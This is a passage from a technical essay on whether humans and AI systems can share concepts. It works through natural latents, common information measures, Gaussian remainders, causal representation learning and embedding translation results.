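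*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves that networks of a certain kind, trained separately on different types of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided each pair of training examples consists of two observations of the same scene. This supports the case for shared concepts, because the networks need not receive the same type of data. It also supports the critics' point that the amount of data is not enough, since agreement depends on how the observations relate to the world and to each other.

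*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) describes new evidence that the representations in language models match closely after a simple rotation and rescaling. But models that learn from human writing should have similar representations whether they have learned the structure of the world or the structure of human writing, so their similarity can't show which they have learned.

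A reader of *An Ontology of Representations* reported mixed results from training a network on which items occur near each other in a sequence. When the network could memorise its training data, it reached 97 percent accuracy, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. With more data than it could memorise, the same design reached only 42.75 percent accuracy, yet it sorted unfamiliar novels into coherent groups without retraining. Networks of the same design can thus learn very different things depending on how much their data require them to generalise.

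The reader's other results suggest that shared records don't explain everything. Shuffling the order of the data removed 95 percent of the signal, so the network had learned something about sequence. The method worked on gene expression, the activity levels of genes in cells, as well as on text. It scored 0.902 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5, while a simpler measure of similarity scored 0.534. Human storytelling can't explain the success with genes. But using one method to find structure in two kinds of data is weaker evidence than finding the same concept in both, and people chose and built the instruments that measured the genes.

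### Concepts made for conversation

People also receive different data from one another, yet they share concepts. A reader suggested one explanation, that people have to talk, in a discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's model of semantics. The model concerns how listeners attach words to the variables in their own heads. The discussion used Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that predict using short programs, as its example.

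A learner that predicts its own perceptions starts its model of the world from its own point of view. Two such learners in the same room would see the same table from different angles. Both might develop a two-part model, with one part describing the room independently of any viewpoint and the other locating the observer in it and predicting what the observer will see. The reader thought that people build such models largely because observer-neutral descriptions are useful for communication. A learner that never talks to anyone lacks that incentive and might organise everything around its own perceptions.

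Wentworth and Lorell's side called this a new and interesting point. They replied that researchers should first understand the concepts that different minds can share, and that even a Solomonoff inductor in a realistic environment might make little use of concepts that can't be shared. Neither side offered evidence.

A learner that moves around has a reason of its own to build the two-part model. Suppose a robot sees 100 objects from 1,000 positions each. A model made only of perceptions has to store 100,000 views. The two-part model stores 100 shapes and one rule of perspective, so it is far shorter, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight. An object's shape is also a good candidate for a natural latent over the robot's own views from two positions, if each view shows enough of the shape. A camera fixed to a wall benefits much less from separating the object from the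 viewpoint. Concepts such as politeness or a promise may depend on communication even for a learner that moves, because they concern what people expect of each other.

Another reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work on language thought that people mostly agree on concepts before anyone speaks, because all human brains learn in almost the same way. If so, conversation matters less than the first reader supposed, but this does little to help the defender's case, since an AI doesn't learn the way a brain does. A language model at least learns from text that people wrote for one another, so it learns concepts that communication has already shaped. An AI trained only on raw sensor readings would have neither a human brain nor human conversation to align its concepts with ours.

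## The case that a concept shared across different views is never exact

The critics' objection concerns concepts that one observer's data leave out. A 2026 series of online posts on Gaussian natural latents describes a different problem with concepts that both observers' data reveal. When two people see the same thing from different positions, each usually has to miss part of any concept that explains why their data agree, and the series calculates how much.

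Suppose two cameras film a room from opposite corners, and Alice sees only one feed while Bob sees only the other. A view is the data one observer receives, such as Alice's feed. The two views are correlated because they show the same room, but each contains details the other lacks.

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice and Bob both model X₁ and X₂, and the question is whether Bob's latent determines Alice's. Here Alice sees only X₁ and Bob sees only X₂, and the question is whether each can work out the same latent Λ from their own view. Alice's remainder, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), is the information about Λ that Bob's view would add to hers. Bob's remainder is I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). These remainders are the errors in the stochastic form of redundancy, so they exclude noise in the latent that neither view reveals.

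### What both observers can know for certain

In the strictest sense, what Alice and Bob share is a variable that each can compute from their own view with no chance of disagreement. The documentation of dit, a software library for information theory, describes this as a game in which isolated players each see one variable and must all write down the same symbol, while trying to make it as informative as possible. The entropy of the best symbol is the Gács–Körner common information, which Péter Gács and János Körner introduced in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973).

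A little noise in a shared bit can create a large gap between mutual information and Gács–Körner common information. Suppose Alice's view is a fair coin flip and Bob's is a copy of it. Both measures equal 1 bit. If a fresh coin flip replaces Bob's copy in 1 percent of cases, the views differ 0.5 percent of the time. The mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner common information falls to zero.

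The information Alice and Bob can share exactly falls to zero because all four combinations of heads and tails can now occur. When Alice sees heads, Bob may see either side, so he must write the same symbol for both. The same reasoning applies to Alice. The only symbol that always matches is one they agreed on beforehand, and it contains no information.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof of Gács and Körner's result that nobody can extract common information, even from long sequences of independent pairs, unless the possible values fall into separate blocks. Some values of Alice's view then never occur with some values of Bob's, as with lamps that always match in colour. Even slight noise can connect the blocks, a fragility related to that of the tiny-mixtures counterexample.

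Certainty is a strict requirement, though. If Alice and Bob each write down the side they see, their answers match 99.5 percent of the time, which is good enough for most purposes.

### What explains all their agreement

Aaron Wyner's 1975 measure starts from mediation instead. The Wyner common information is the least information about the two views that an exact mediator can contain.

*Wyner's Common Information* (Xu, Liu and Chen, 2013) gives the quantity a practical meaning. Suppose a sender has to describe both views using one common message to Alice and Bob and a private message to each. If the sender keeps the total length as short as possible, the common message must be at least as long as the Wyner common information.

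A latent that explains all the agreement between two views usually contains more information about them than their mutual information. The two noisy "hot" or "cold" sensors, which agree 90 percent of the time, have 0.53 bits of mutual information. The simplest latent that explains all their agreement is a hidden fair coin that each sensor copies with an independent 5.3 percent chance of error, and it contains 0.87 bits of information about the readings.

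The Gács–Körner quantity is at most the mutual information, which is at most the Wyner quantity. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, as they are for the matching lamps. For the sensors, they are 0, 0.53 and 0.87 bits respectively.

### The sum rule

These gaps determine how large the remainders must be. The derivation uses only the chain rule for mutual information: what two variables reveal about a third is what one reveals alone plus what the other adds. Applied to the latent and the two views, it gives

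I(Λ; X₁, X₂) = I(Λ; X₂) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)

The last term is Bob's remainder, so

Bob's remainder = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(Λ; X₂)

For Alice's remainder, consider what her view and the latent together reveal about Bob's view. Adding them in either order must give the same total:

I(X₁; X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The second term on the left is Alice's remainder, and the last term on the right is the mediation error ε_med. Rearranging gives

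Alice's remainder = I(Λ; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + ε_med

Adding the two remainders cancels I(Λ; X₂):

Total remainder = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + ε_med

The rule holds for every latent and probability distribution for which these quantities are finite. If a latent contains more than the views share, or leaves some of their agreement unexplained, the difference appears in at least one observer's remainder.

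For the two sensors, a copy of the first sensor has a total remainder of 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Wyner's hidden coin lowers the total to 0.87 − 0.53 = 0.34 bits, or 0.17 for each view. Wyner's latent is defined as the exact mediator that contains the least information, so no other exact mediator has a smaller total.

### Half a bit per view

To get general formulas, the series assumes that the views are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their measurements follows a bell curve. Suppose software attached to each camera reports how far a chair stands from the wall. The chair's position varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and each camera adds its own independent error. The correlation r between the two reports equals the fraction of each report's variance that comes from the chair's position.

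The mutual information between the views is

I(X₁; X₂) = ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − r²)]

The chair's position mediates exactly, and it is also the simplest exact mediator. Xu, Liu and Chen calculated how much information such a mediator contains:

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) = ½ log₂ [(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With no mediation error, the sum rule gives a total remainder of log₂(1 + r). Alice and Bob have equally good cameras, so each of them has half:

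Remainder per view = ½ log₂(1 + r)

The table gives the results in bits, followed by the standard deviation of Alice's best estimate of the chair's position.

| Correlation r | Shared by the views | Contained in the latent | Remainder per view | Alice's view alone | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 71 cm | 58 cm |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 32 cm | 23 cm |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 10 cm | 7 cm |

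At a correlation of 0.5, each observer's remainder is larger than the part the two views share, but at 0.9 it is less than half the size of the shared part.

The remainder grows as the cameras improve. With good cameras, a second reading as good as the first nearly halves the variance of Alice's estimate, and halving the variance adds half a bit of information no matter how small the variance already is. With poor cameras, Alice relies more on her knowledge of where the chair usually stands, so a second reading adds less.

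However, if the correlation is exactly 1, the remainder drops from nearly half a bit to zero, because the two reports are identical and Alice and Bob can both use the report itself as their latent.

The biased coin shows that the half bit doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip the same coin 1,000 times, and the latent is its bias, which mediates exactly. If the coin is nearly fair, Alice's flips determine the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, and adding Bob's narrows this to 1.1. This again halves the variance, so the remainder is close to half a bit. With only one flip each and every bias equally likely at the start, the remainder is about 0.20 bits.

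Describing the bias of a six-sided die takes five separate numbers. Doubling a long run of rolls halves the variance of each number, which leaves a remainder of about half a bit per number, or 2.5 bits in total. A concept made up of many continuous quantities therefore has a larger remainder than a concept with only one.

### Trading one error for the other

Alice and Bob can reduce their remainders if they accept a latent that doesn't explain all the agreement between their views. Let α be the correlation that remains between the views once someone knows the latent. For Gaussian views and a Gaussian latent, the mediation error is then

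ε_med = ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − α²)]

By the sum rule, the latent with the smallest total remainder at a given mediation error is the one that contains the least information. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found that minimum. The hard part was to rule out latents with some unusual distribution that might do better than a Gaussian one, and they proved that none does. Their minimum is

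I(Λ; X₁, X₂) = ½ log₂ [(1 + r)(1 − α) / ((1 − r)(1 + α))]

Putting this into the sum rule and dividing the total equally gives the trade-off curve:

Remainder per view = ½ log₂ [(1 + r) / (1 + α)]

When α = 0, the latent explains everything, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When α = r, the latent is a constant that explains nothing, and the remainder is zero.

Tolerating a small mediation error makes the remainders much smaller. If Alice and Bob accept a leftover correlation of 0.3 at r = 0.9, the mediation error is 0.07 bits, about 6 percent of what their views share, but each remainder falls by about 40 percent, from 0.46 to 0.27 bits.

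There is still a limit to how small a latent can make all three errors. The mediation error equals each of the two remainders when α = r / (1 + r). At r = 0.9, all three errors are then 0.18 bits, so every possible latent has at least one error that large. This limit rises to 0.21 bits as r approaches 1.

The series concludes that views can share rich concepts with little error when they overlap a lot, but have nothing worth sharing when they overlap little. The curve supports this and gives a precise threshold if the three errors count equally. When the leftover correlation is α, explaining a little more agreement adds (1 − α) / α times that amount to the total remainder. If α is below 0.5, the remainder grows by more than the extra agreement explained, so the total error rises. For views with a correlation of 0.5 or less, no latent has a smaller total error than a constant. At a correlation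 of 0.9, the best latent has a total error of 0.55 bits, against 1.20 for a constant. The threshold would move if Alice and Bob cared more about one kind of error than another.

### Which features the shared concept keeps

A camera feed shows many features, and some appear more clearly than others in both views. For Gaussian views, the standard method of canonical correlation analysis turns the measurements into pairs of features, one from each view. The two features in a pair are correlated with each other but independent of all the other pairs.

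The series stated that the best shared concept keeps the strongly correlated features and drops the weak ones entirely, and left the proof for a later post. Sula and Gastpar had already proved this for Gaussian views. For a given total mediation error, the latent that contains the least information reduces the leftover correlation of every strong feature to the same level, and contains nothing about features whose correlation is already below that level.

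The latent loses weak features first because leaving them unexplained simplifies it most efficiently. When a feature's leftover correlation is α, each further small amount of unexplained agreement removes 1/α times that amount of information from the latent. It is therefore best to raise the leftover correlation of all features together. Once it reaches a weak feature's full correlation, the latent no longer contains any information about that feature.

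Gastpar and Sula (2020), in *Common Information Components Analysis*, give the exact thresholds. Suppose the two views show an object's shape with a correlation of 0.9, its colour with 0.6 and its position with 0.3. Together they share 1.59 bits. The best latent changes as Alice and Bob accept more mediation error:

- Below 0.20 bits, it contains all three features.
- From 0.20 to 0.71 bits, it contains shape and colour.
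- From 0.71 to 1.59 bits, it contains only shape.
- From 1.59 bits upwards, it is a constant.

In the example, position fades before it disappears, although the number of features does fall in steps. The latent contains 0.45 bits about position when the mediation error is zero, 0.14 bits when it is 0.1, and 0.03 bits when it is 0.18. The series says that correlations tend to weaken as observers move apart, but it overstates the contrast when it predicts that their shared concepts will lose features one at a time instead of blurring gradually.

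The prediction also depends on how much error the observers tolerate, which the theorem does not specify. If they require exact mediation, the latent keeps every feature with any correlation at all. The features may also not match human categories, because the method chooses whichever combinations of measurements correlate best. One of them might be a mixture of shape and colour that nobody has a word for. One test suggested in the series is to look for the predicted losses in the representations that neural networks learn, which would show whether real learners behave like the ideal latent.

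### How much the remainder matters

For a precise measurement, half a bit is a modest loss. At a correlation of 0.99, Alice can locate the chair to within 10 centimetres, and Bob's view would improve this to 7. Her remainder, the information Bob's view would add, is 13 percent of the information in the latent, compared with 37 percent at a correlation of 0.5. This share shrinks as the views become more alike, even though the remainder approaches half a bit. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* claims only that the theory can establish an approximate match between two agents' latents in some cases, which is compatible with a loss of this size.

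For a yes-or-no concept, such as the shared bit with 1 percent noise, Wyner's formula and the sum rule give a remainder of only 0.02 bits per view at exact mediation, far below half a bit. The remainder shrinks towards zero as the noise disappears, without the sudden drop at the end that occurs in the Gaussian case. That drop occurs because a continuous quantity always has further decimal places for a second view to sharpen.

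A rougher concept can therefore be easier to share than a precise one. In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gave the example of a cold room in which a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples. Neither sign shows the exact temperature, but either may show whether the room is below a certain point. According to the same discussion, this works only if both signs appear at about the same temperature. If the mirror fogs at 15 degrees and the goose pimples appear at 10, only the mirror indicates a cold room at temperatures in between.

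The series makes the stronger claim that observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. But a remainder measures what Alice doesn't know about the latent's value, and she and Bob can still mean the same thing by the latent. Two people whose thermometers read 20.1 and 20.3 degrees have the same concept of temperature. If Bob is an AI that can report what it sees, Alice can learn from it what her view lacks, as in the proposal to read a human concept from an AI that has seen more. The remainder matters most when Alice has to check the AI's report using her view alone.

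The formulas are also much less general than the sum rule. The structure of the universe is not even approximately Gaussian, as acknowledged in the series. Gastpar and Sula noted in 2020 that the minimum that determines the trade-off curve had no known formula for most distributions, including the pair of noisy yes-or-no sensors when some mediation error is allowed.

Gastpar and Sula also give an example in which Alice sees two bits and Bob sees two others. Any two of the four bits are independent, so every correlation is zero. For Gaussian views, that would mean the views had nothing in common, but here, whether Alice's bits match each other helps predict whether Bob's do. Canonical correlation analysis misses this relationship. Gastpar and Sula's more general method, which looks for the simplest latent that explains the agreement, recovers the relevant feature of each view, which is whether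 its two bits match.

All of these calculations assume the joint distribution of the two views is known. Alice can't learn the correlation between her camera and Bob's from her own feed, however long she watches, because many different correlations are compatible with what she sees. To estimate it, she needs some paired data, such as recordings from both cameras at the same moments, or assumptions about how the room produces both feeds.

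## The case that shared variables can be recovered without shared observations

We can infer how the human's data and the AI's data are related from assumptions about how the world produces each set. Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the variables behind raw data, have proved several theorems showing this. The theorems apply even if the human and the AI have no observables in common, as long as both observe the same world and each observer's data depend on it in a sufficiently orderly way.

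### Hidden factors and partial views

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, describe the state of the world by a list of hidden factors, which may influence each other. Each observer receives an unknown function of some of them:

x = f(z_S)

Here S is the set of factors that affect the view x. For example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI may show the damage to the tissue around it, and a blood test may show an infection. The results are paired because they concern the same patient in the same condition.

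Pairing matters because a single view doesn't determine the factors, even if they are independent. Suppose two independent factors follow the same bell curve, so that plotting them gives a round cloud of points. Rotating each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged, but each new coordinate mixes both factors. Someone who saw only one view couldn't tell whether the original or the rotated coordinates had generated it.

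For paired views, Yao and colleagues train an encoder for each observer, a function that turns the view into a short list of numbers. The training rewards encoders for giving the same list at the same moment, and for spreading their lists evenly over the whole range. Encoders that do both perfectly capture all the factors the views share and nothing else. The proof runs as follows:

1. Perfect encoders exist. Each one can undo f, keep the shared factors and rescale them until they are evenly spread.
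2. Private factors drop out. If the AI's encoder responded to a factor that doesn't affect the human's view, a change in that factor would alter the AI's list but not the human's, and the lists would no longer match.
3. No shared factor is lost. A smooth function that folded or flattened the shared factors would make the numbers bunch up somewhere, so they wouldn't be evenly spread.

The encoders recover the shared factors up to a smooth invertible function, so they may stretch or mix the factors, but the original values can always be worked out. The theorem assumes that f is smooth and invertible, so each view determines every factor that affects it. It also assumes that the factors vary continuously and that almost every combination of values can occur. The shared factors don't have to be independent. In simulations with independent factors, the learned numbers explained almost all the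 variation in the shared factors and almost none in the private ones.

### Six factors in a greenhouse

Suppose six factors describe a greenhouse: (1) carbon dioxide level, (2) soil acidity, (3) temperature, (4) brightness, (5) flower scent and (6) fan noise. The AI's instruments respond to factors 1 to 4, and the human's senses respond to factors 3 to 6.

The paired records are enough to match temperature and brightness together, but not to separate them. For example, the encoders might output their sum and difference. The human can still translate the AI's outputs, because they know the temperature from their own view and can learn which function of their own two outputs gives it, then apply that function to the AI's. Adding a third observer who sensed temperature but not brightness would separate the two, because temperature would then be the only factor common to all three views.

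Only the AI observes carbon dioxide and soil acidity, and only the human observes scent and noise. As with the species of the pines, the human can infer carbon dioxide only to the extent that it depends on something they sense. If carbon dioxide has a correlation of 0.5 with temperature and none with the other three variables the human senses, the best linear estimate from the human's observations leaves 75 percent of its variance unexplained.

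Yao and colleagues also state that the AI can isolate its private factors as a block if they are independent of the shared ones. This holds for a single private factor, but with two, independence alone is not enough. If carbon dioxide and acidity follow the same bell curve, rotating the pair by an angle that depends on the temperature would produce two new variables. These would still be independent of temperature and fit the data equally well, but they would no longer describe carbon dioxide and acidity alone.

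If the private factors on the two sides are independent given temperature and brightness, the shared pair is an exact natural latent over the two views. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) explain that when the factors are independent and the views are invertible, the shared factors contain everything that both observers can know for certain. Invertibility therefore removes the remainder that noisy Gaussian views leave. If carbon dioxide affected the scent directly, mediation would fail, but each observer could still work out the shared pair.

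To train the encoders, someone has to pair the human's records with the AI's, though neither observer needs to understand the other's raw data. In a greenhouse, pairing them takes little more than a clock on each device. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when the observers collect their views at different times.

### Stronger assumptions, closer recovery

A smooth invertible function can distort distances badly. Two situations that are nearly the same in the world may be far apart in the recovered numbers. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, obtain a tighter result, recovery up to a rotation, by assuming more about the factors. They use a nonlinear version of canonical correlation analysis, in which neural networks take the place of weighted sums of measurements. Each view has the form

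x = g(s), where s = A c + ε

The vector c contains the shared factors, the matrix A mixes them, ε is private noise, and g is an unknown smooth invertible function. The noise must be independent of the shared factors and of the noise in other views, and all of them must follow one of a few standard distributions, such as the Gaussian.

When the encoders have a limited number of outputs, the weakest shared feature's correlation must also exceed the square of the strongest one's. Suppose temperature has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views and brightness has 0.6. The square of temperature, suitably centred, then has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, so encoders with two outputs score best by outputting temperature and its square and leaving out brightness. Higher powers of temperature give features with correlations of 0.73 and 0.66, so brightness appears only with a fifth output. In the experiments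 by Han and colleagues, recovery improved sharply once the features met this condition. The recovered directions were then off by an average of about 5 degrees on simulated data and 8 degrees on rendered images.

The noise enters before g, so undoing g doesn't remove it. The method finds which features of each view carry the shared signal, but each observer's reading of it is still noisy. If signal and noise are equally strong, the two readings have a correlation of only 0.5, and the Gaussian remainder returns.

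With three or more views, the method keeps only the features that all the views share. Han and colleagues leave to future work cases where some of the shared factors are entirely missing from a view.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study paired views in which each factor changes independently by a random amount from one view to the next. They prove that, in this class of worlds, their training method is guaranteed to recover the factors up to a rotation only if the factors are Gaussian. The setup also assumes that the same function generates both views, so it fits one camera at two moments better than a human and an AI with different sensors.

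### Matching two records without pairs

Biologists can photograph a cell or sequence its genetic material, but either process destroys the cell, so they often have no paired records of the same cell. Sturma, Drton and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* that two such records can still be matched if each is a linear mixture of hidden factors.

Their procedure first applies independent component analysis to each record. This standard method separates a linear mixture into independent sources, but it can't determine their order or sign. The procedure then compares sources between the two records and treats any pair with the same distribution as the same hidden variable.

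Suppose the six greenhouse factors are independent and the two records are linear mixtures of them taken on different days. The AI finds four sources with skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2. The human finds sources with skewness of 1.5, 2.2, 0.7 and 3.1. If the sources at 1.5 and 2.2 also match in their full distributions, they are the shared factors, temperature and brightness. But if fan noise had the same distribution as carbon dioxide, the procedure would wrongly treat them as one factor.

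Sturma and colleagues therefore assume that no two sources have the same distribution, even after one is flipped left to right. They show that this condition is in most cases necessary as well as sufficient. The sources must also be lopsided, which rules out Gaussian distributions, and each record must contain enough separate measurements to determine all its sources. Distributions picked at random would almost surely differ, but similar ones are easy to confuse when data is limited. In simulations, adding a third record made false matches much rarer.

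The match still requires both observers to sample the same population. If the AI recorded the greenhouse in summer and the human in winter, the temperature would have a different distribution in each record and the match would fail. This requirement replaces the original theorem's agreement about observables with agreement about the distributions of hidden variables, which is harder to check. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) assume less stability across datasets in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, and show that a learner can separate factors whose range or variance is stable from factors that change.

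### Translating between language models

The most striking results without paired data come from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent passages. Different models give the same sentence very different numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of models using a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. The translator had to produce embeddings that looked like the target model's, recover the original embeddings when translating back, and preserve the similarities between passages.

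To test it, they translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate embeddings from the target model was that of the same passage. It was more than 90 percent of the time for most pairs of models, and 82 percent of the time for the worst pair.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results with a simpler method that shows where the information comes from. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and compares the similarities between clusters. Suppose the first model's clusters P, Q and R have similarities of 0.6 for P and Q, 0.2 for P and R, and 0.1 for Q and R. The second model's clusters U, V and W have similarities of 0.6 for U and W, 0.2 for V and W, and 0.1 for U and V. The only matching that fits is P with W, Q with U, and R with V. If all three similarities were equal, any matching would fit. The method then finds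 a rotation that lines up the clusters and refines it using individual sentences. With 60,000 sentences in total, including those for testing, it found the right match 96 to 100 percent of the time.

However, these models all process English text, their training is similar, and both sets of passages come from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. In the critics' spreadsheet analogy, the two models have different rows but the same columns, since any sentence given to one could also be given to the other. This is the mild form of the problem.

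The results were worse when the models had less in common with each other or with the training data. Jha and colleagues tested the same translators on medical records, and the rate of correct matches fell to between 1 and 60 percent for models built on different base networks. They also trained translators for CLIP, a model that learned from images as well as text. The best translator into CLIP was right 35 percent of the time and the best one out of it 72 percent, but several CLIP translators were right 1 percent of the time or less. Even these tests used only text, so they provide little evidence about an AI whose sensors measure something no human has written about.

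### From an agent's old model to its new one

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) addresses a related problem, in which an agent has a goal defined in terms of its old model of the world and then adopts a better model. De Blanc proposes finding a map from each state of the new model to probabilities over the states of the old one, and another map back. The maps should let either model simulate the other, so that translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back gives nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

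In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search for the best maps between the old and new cells matched each new end with the corresponding old end, and the second and fourth new cells with the second and third old ones. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The goal therefore moved to the new right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, standing in the new middle cell would have partly satisfied it, with a value of about 0.5.

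Here the two models share all their sensors and actions, and de Blanc leaves the case of replaced sensors open. The corridor suggests that shared actions could help match the models even without shared sensors. If the two models had different sensors but the same two actions, the right-hand end would still be the cell where moving right has no effect. If the actions had no common labels either, a map that swapped left and right would fit just as well, and the agent might go to the wrong end. A human and an AI that see different data may still be able to take the same actions.

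### Are human senses invertible?

The theorem for paired views requires that a human's view determine every factor that affects it. Human vision doesn't meet this requirement. A chair 1 metre tall seen from 2 metres away makes the same size image in one eye as a chair 2 metres tall seen from 4 metres away. Size and distance both affect the image, but the image determines only their ratio. Colour vision also loses information, because the eye's three types of cone reduce the whole spectrum of light to three numbers.

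Without invertibility, the proof fails at its first step, because no encoder can undo the view. Redefining the factors sometimes fixes this. If the human's view depends only on the ratio of size to distance, that ratio can serve as a single factor. An AI with a laser rangefinder sees both size and distance, so it can compute the ratio too. The theorem then applies, but it matches the chair's apparent size rather than its real size.

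More data can also help. If the human steps 1 metre towards the chair, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1 for the small chair but only to 0.67 for the large one. Two images and a known step are enough to tell them apart, as long as the chair doesn't move. So whether human senses are invertible depends partly on whether a view means a single glance or several minutes of exploring.

The loss is more serious when an observation mixes a private factor with a shared one. Suppose the AI measures air temperature, while the human feels only warmth, which is the sum of temperature and an independent effect of humidity. If temperature and the humidity effect have equal variance, the correlation between warmth and temperature is 0.71. But apart from constants, no function of warmth always equals a function of temperature, so the human and the AI have no variable exactly in common. A second sensation that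 depended only on humidity would let the human subtract its effect and recover the temperature. Without one, they can share only an approximate concept, and the theorem for invertible views gives no measure of how good the approximation will be.

Many human concepts also don't meet the requirement that factors vary continuously. For example, a patient either has an infection or doesn't, and a tree belongs to one species or another. Yao and colleagues acknowledge discrete variables as a gap between their theory and practice, and address them only through experiments.

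## Does a human concept survive when the AI has finer or different sensors?

The recovery theorems assume that each view determines every factor that affects it, but human senses often don't. The uniqueness theorem does not need this assumption if someone can define the human's concept in terms of the AI's data. The concept can then be included directly in the AI's model, and the calculation no longer uses the human's own observations. The arguments below follow from the theorem but are not published results.

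### The theorem inside the AI's model

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two parts of the AI's data, such as the feeds from two cameras, and let R be the human's concept. Suppose some rule connects the two, so that a person with all the AI's data could work out R, or at least its probability. The AI doesn't have to know the rule. For any latent M in the AI's model, the theorem gives

H(R | M) ≤ I(Y₁; Y₂ | M) + H(R | Y₁) + H(R | Y₂)

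The first term on the right is the mediation error of the AI's latent, and the other two are the redundancy errors of the human's concept. All three terms use the AI's own probabilities.

We no longer need to assume that the human and the AI agree on observables. That assumption was needed to transfer the redundancy errors from the human's model to the AI's, but here the errors are already defined in the AI's model. However, the human can't calculate them from human forecasts alone, because the AI's probabilities may be different.

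The converse that Wentworth and Lorell proved also applies inside the AI's model, because the AI could use Y₁ or Y₂ itself as its latent. Suppose Y₁ leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the concept and Y₂ leaves 0.3. Y₂ is itself a perfect mediator, so the worst case is at least 0.3 bits, and no perfect mediator leaves more than 0.4. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on the less informative part. A human concept is guaranteed to survive only if two separate parts of the AI's data each reveal it.

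An AI can store more than it needs, so a concept that fails this test may still be in its latent, but the human has no guarantee of finding it there.

### Finer sensors

Suppose a factory sticks two labels on every crate. Each label has one of eight colours (3 bits) and one of 32 marks in ultraviolet ink (5 bits). The two labels on a crate always match, and all 256 combinations are equally common. A human sees only the colours. The AI has a separate camera for each label, and each camera records both the colour and the mark.

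Here each human observable is a coarse function of one AI observable, X₁ = h₁(Y₁) and X₂ = h₂(Y₂). If the human can read a concept from X₁, anyone with Y₁ can read it too, by first reducing Y₁ to X₁. The same goes for the second label. In the approximate case, knowing Y₁ includes knowing X₁, so

H(R | Y₁) ≤ H(R | X₁)

where both sides use the AI's probabilities. Finer data can therefore only improve redundancy. Any AI latent that mediates between the two labels must determine the colour, however many other things the cameras pick up.

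Translation fails in the other direction. The AI's natural latent is the colour and the mark together, which is 8 bits. The colour gives the human 3 of them and leaves 5 unknown, so a human who guesses the AI's value from the colour will be right once in 32 tries on average.

The colour is also no longer a natural latent in the AI's model. Given the colour, the two labels still share the 5-bit mark, so the colour has a mediation error of 5 bits. But it is still a redund, which is all the theorem requires of the human's concept.

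In the exact case, the AI's concepts always subdivide the human's. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes the variable behind the Gács–Körner common information as the finest grouping of possible values that each of two observers can determine alone. For the two cameras, this grouping has 256 groups. *Round Complexity in the Local Transformations of Quantum and Classical States* (2016) states the general fact that any other variable each observer can compute alone is a function of this one. The colour can be computed from either label, so each colour consists of 32 whole groups. Better cameras can therefore split a human category into smaller ones, but they can't produce an AI category that is half red and half blue.

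The extra detail makes the translation harder to learn. Suppose the AI gives its 256 values arbitrary numbers, and the human learns which colour goes with each number by inspecting crates. The human would need to inspect about 1,570 crates on average to see every number at least once, compared with about 22 if the AI recorded only colours. Each additional bit that the human can't see roughly doubles the number of crates needed, unless the AI's numbers have some structure that lets the human generalise.

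### Sensors that split a human reading

A human observable may also depend on many of the AI's sensors. This causes no problem if no two human observables depend on the same sensor. Suppose one human observable depends on the AI's first 500 sensors and another on its next 500. The human can treat each set as a single part. A latent that makes all 1,000 sensors independent also makes the two sets independent, so the argument for finer sensors applies.

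The human concept breaks down when both human readings depend on the same sensors. Many staircases have a light with a switch at each end, and the light is on when one switch is up and the other is down. A human can see the light from the top of the stairs or from the bottom. These two readings always match, so the state of the light is a one-bit natural latent for the human.

The AI has a sensor on each of the two switches but can't observe the light. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. An empty latent then mediates perfectly between the switches, and it contains no information about the light.

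The redundancy condition fails because the position of one switch gives no information about the light, since the other could be up or down. Each redundancy error is therefore a full bit. The theorem's bound is then 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which places no limit on a one-bit concept.

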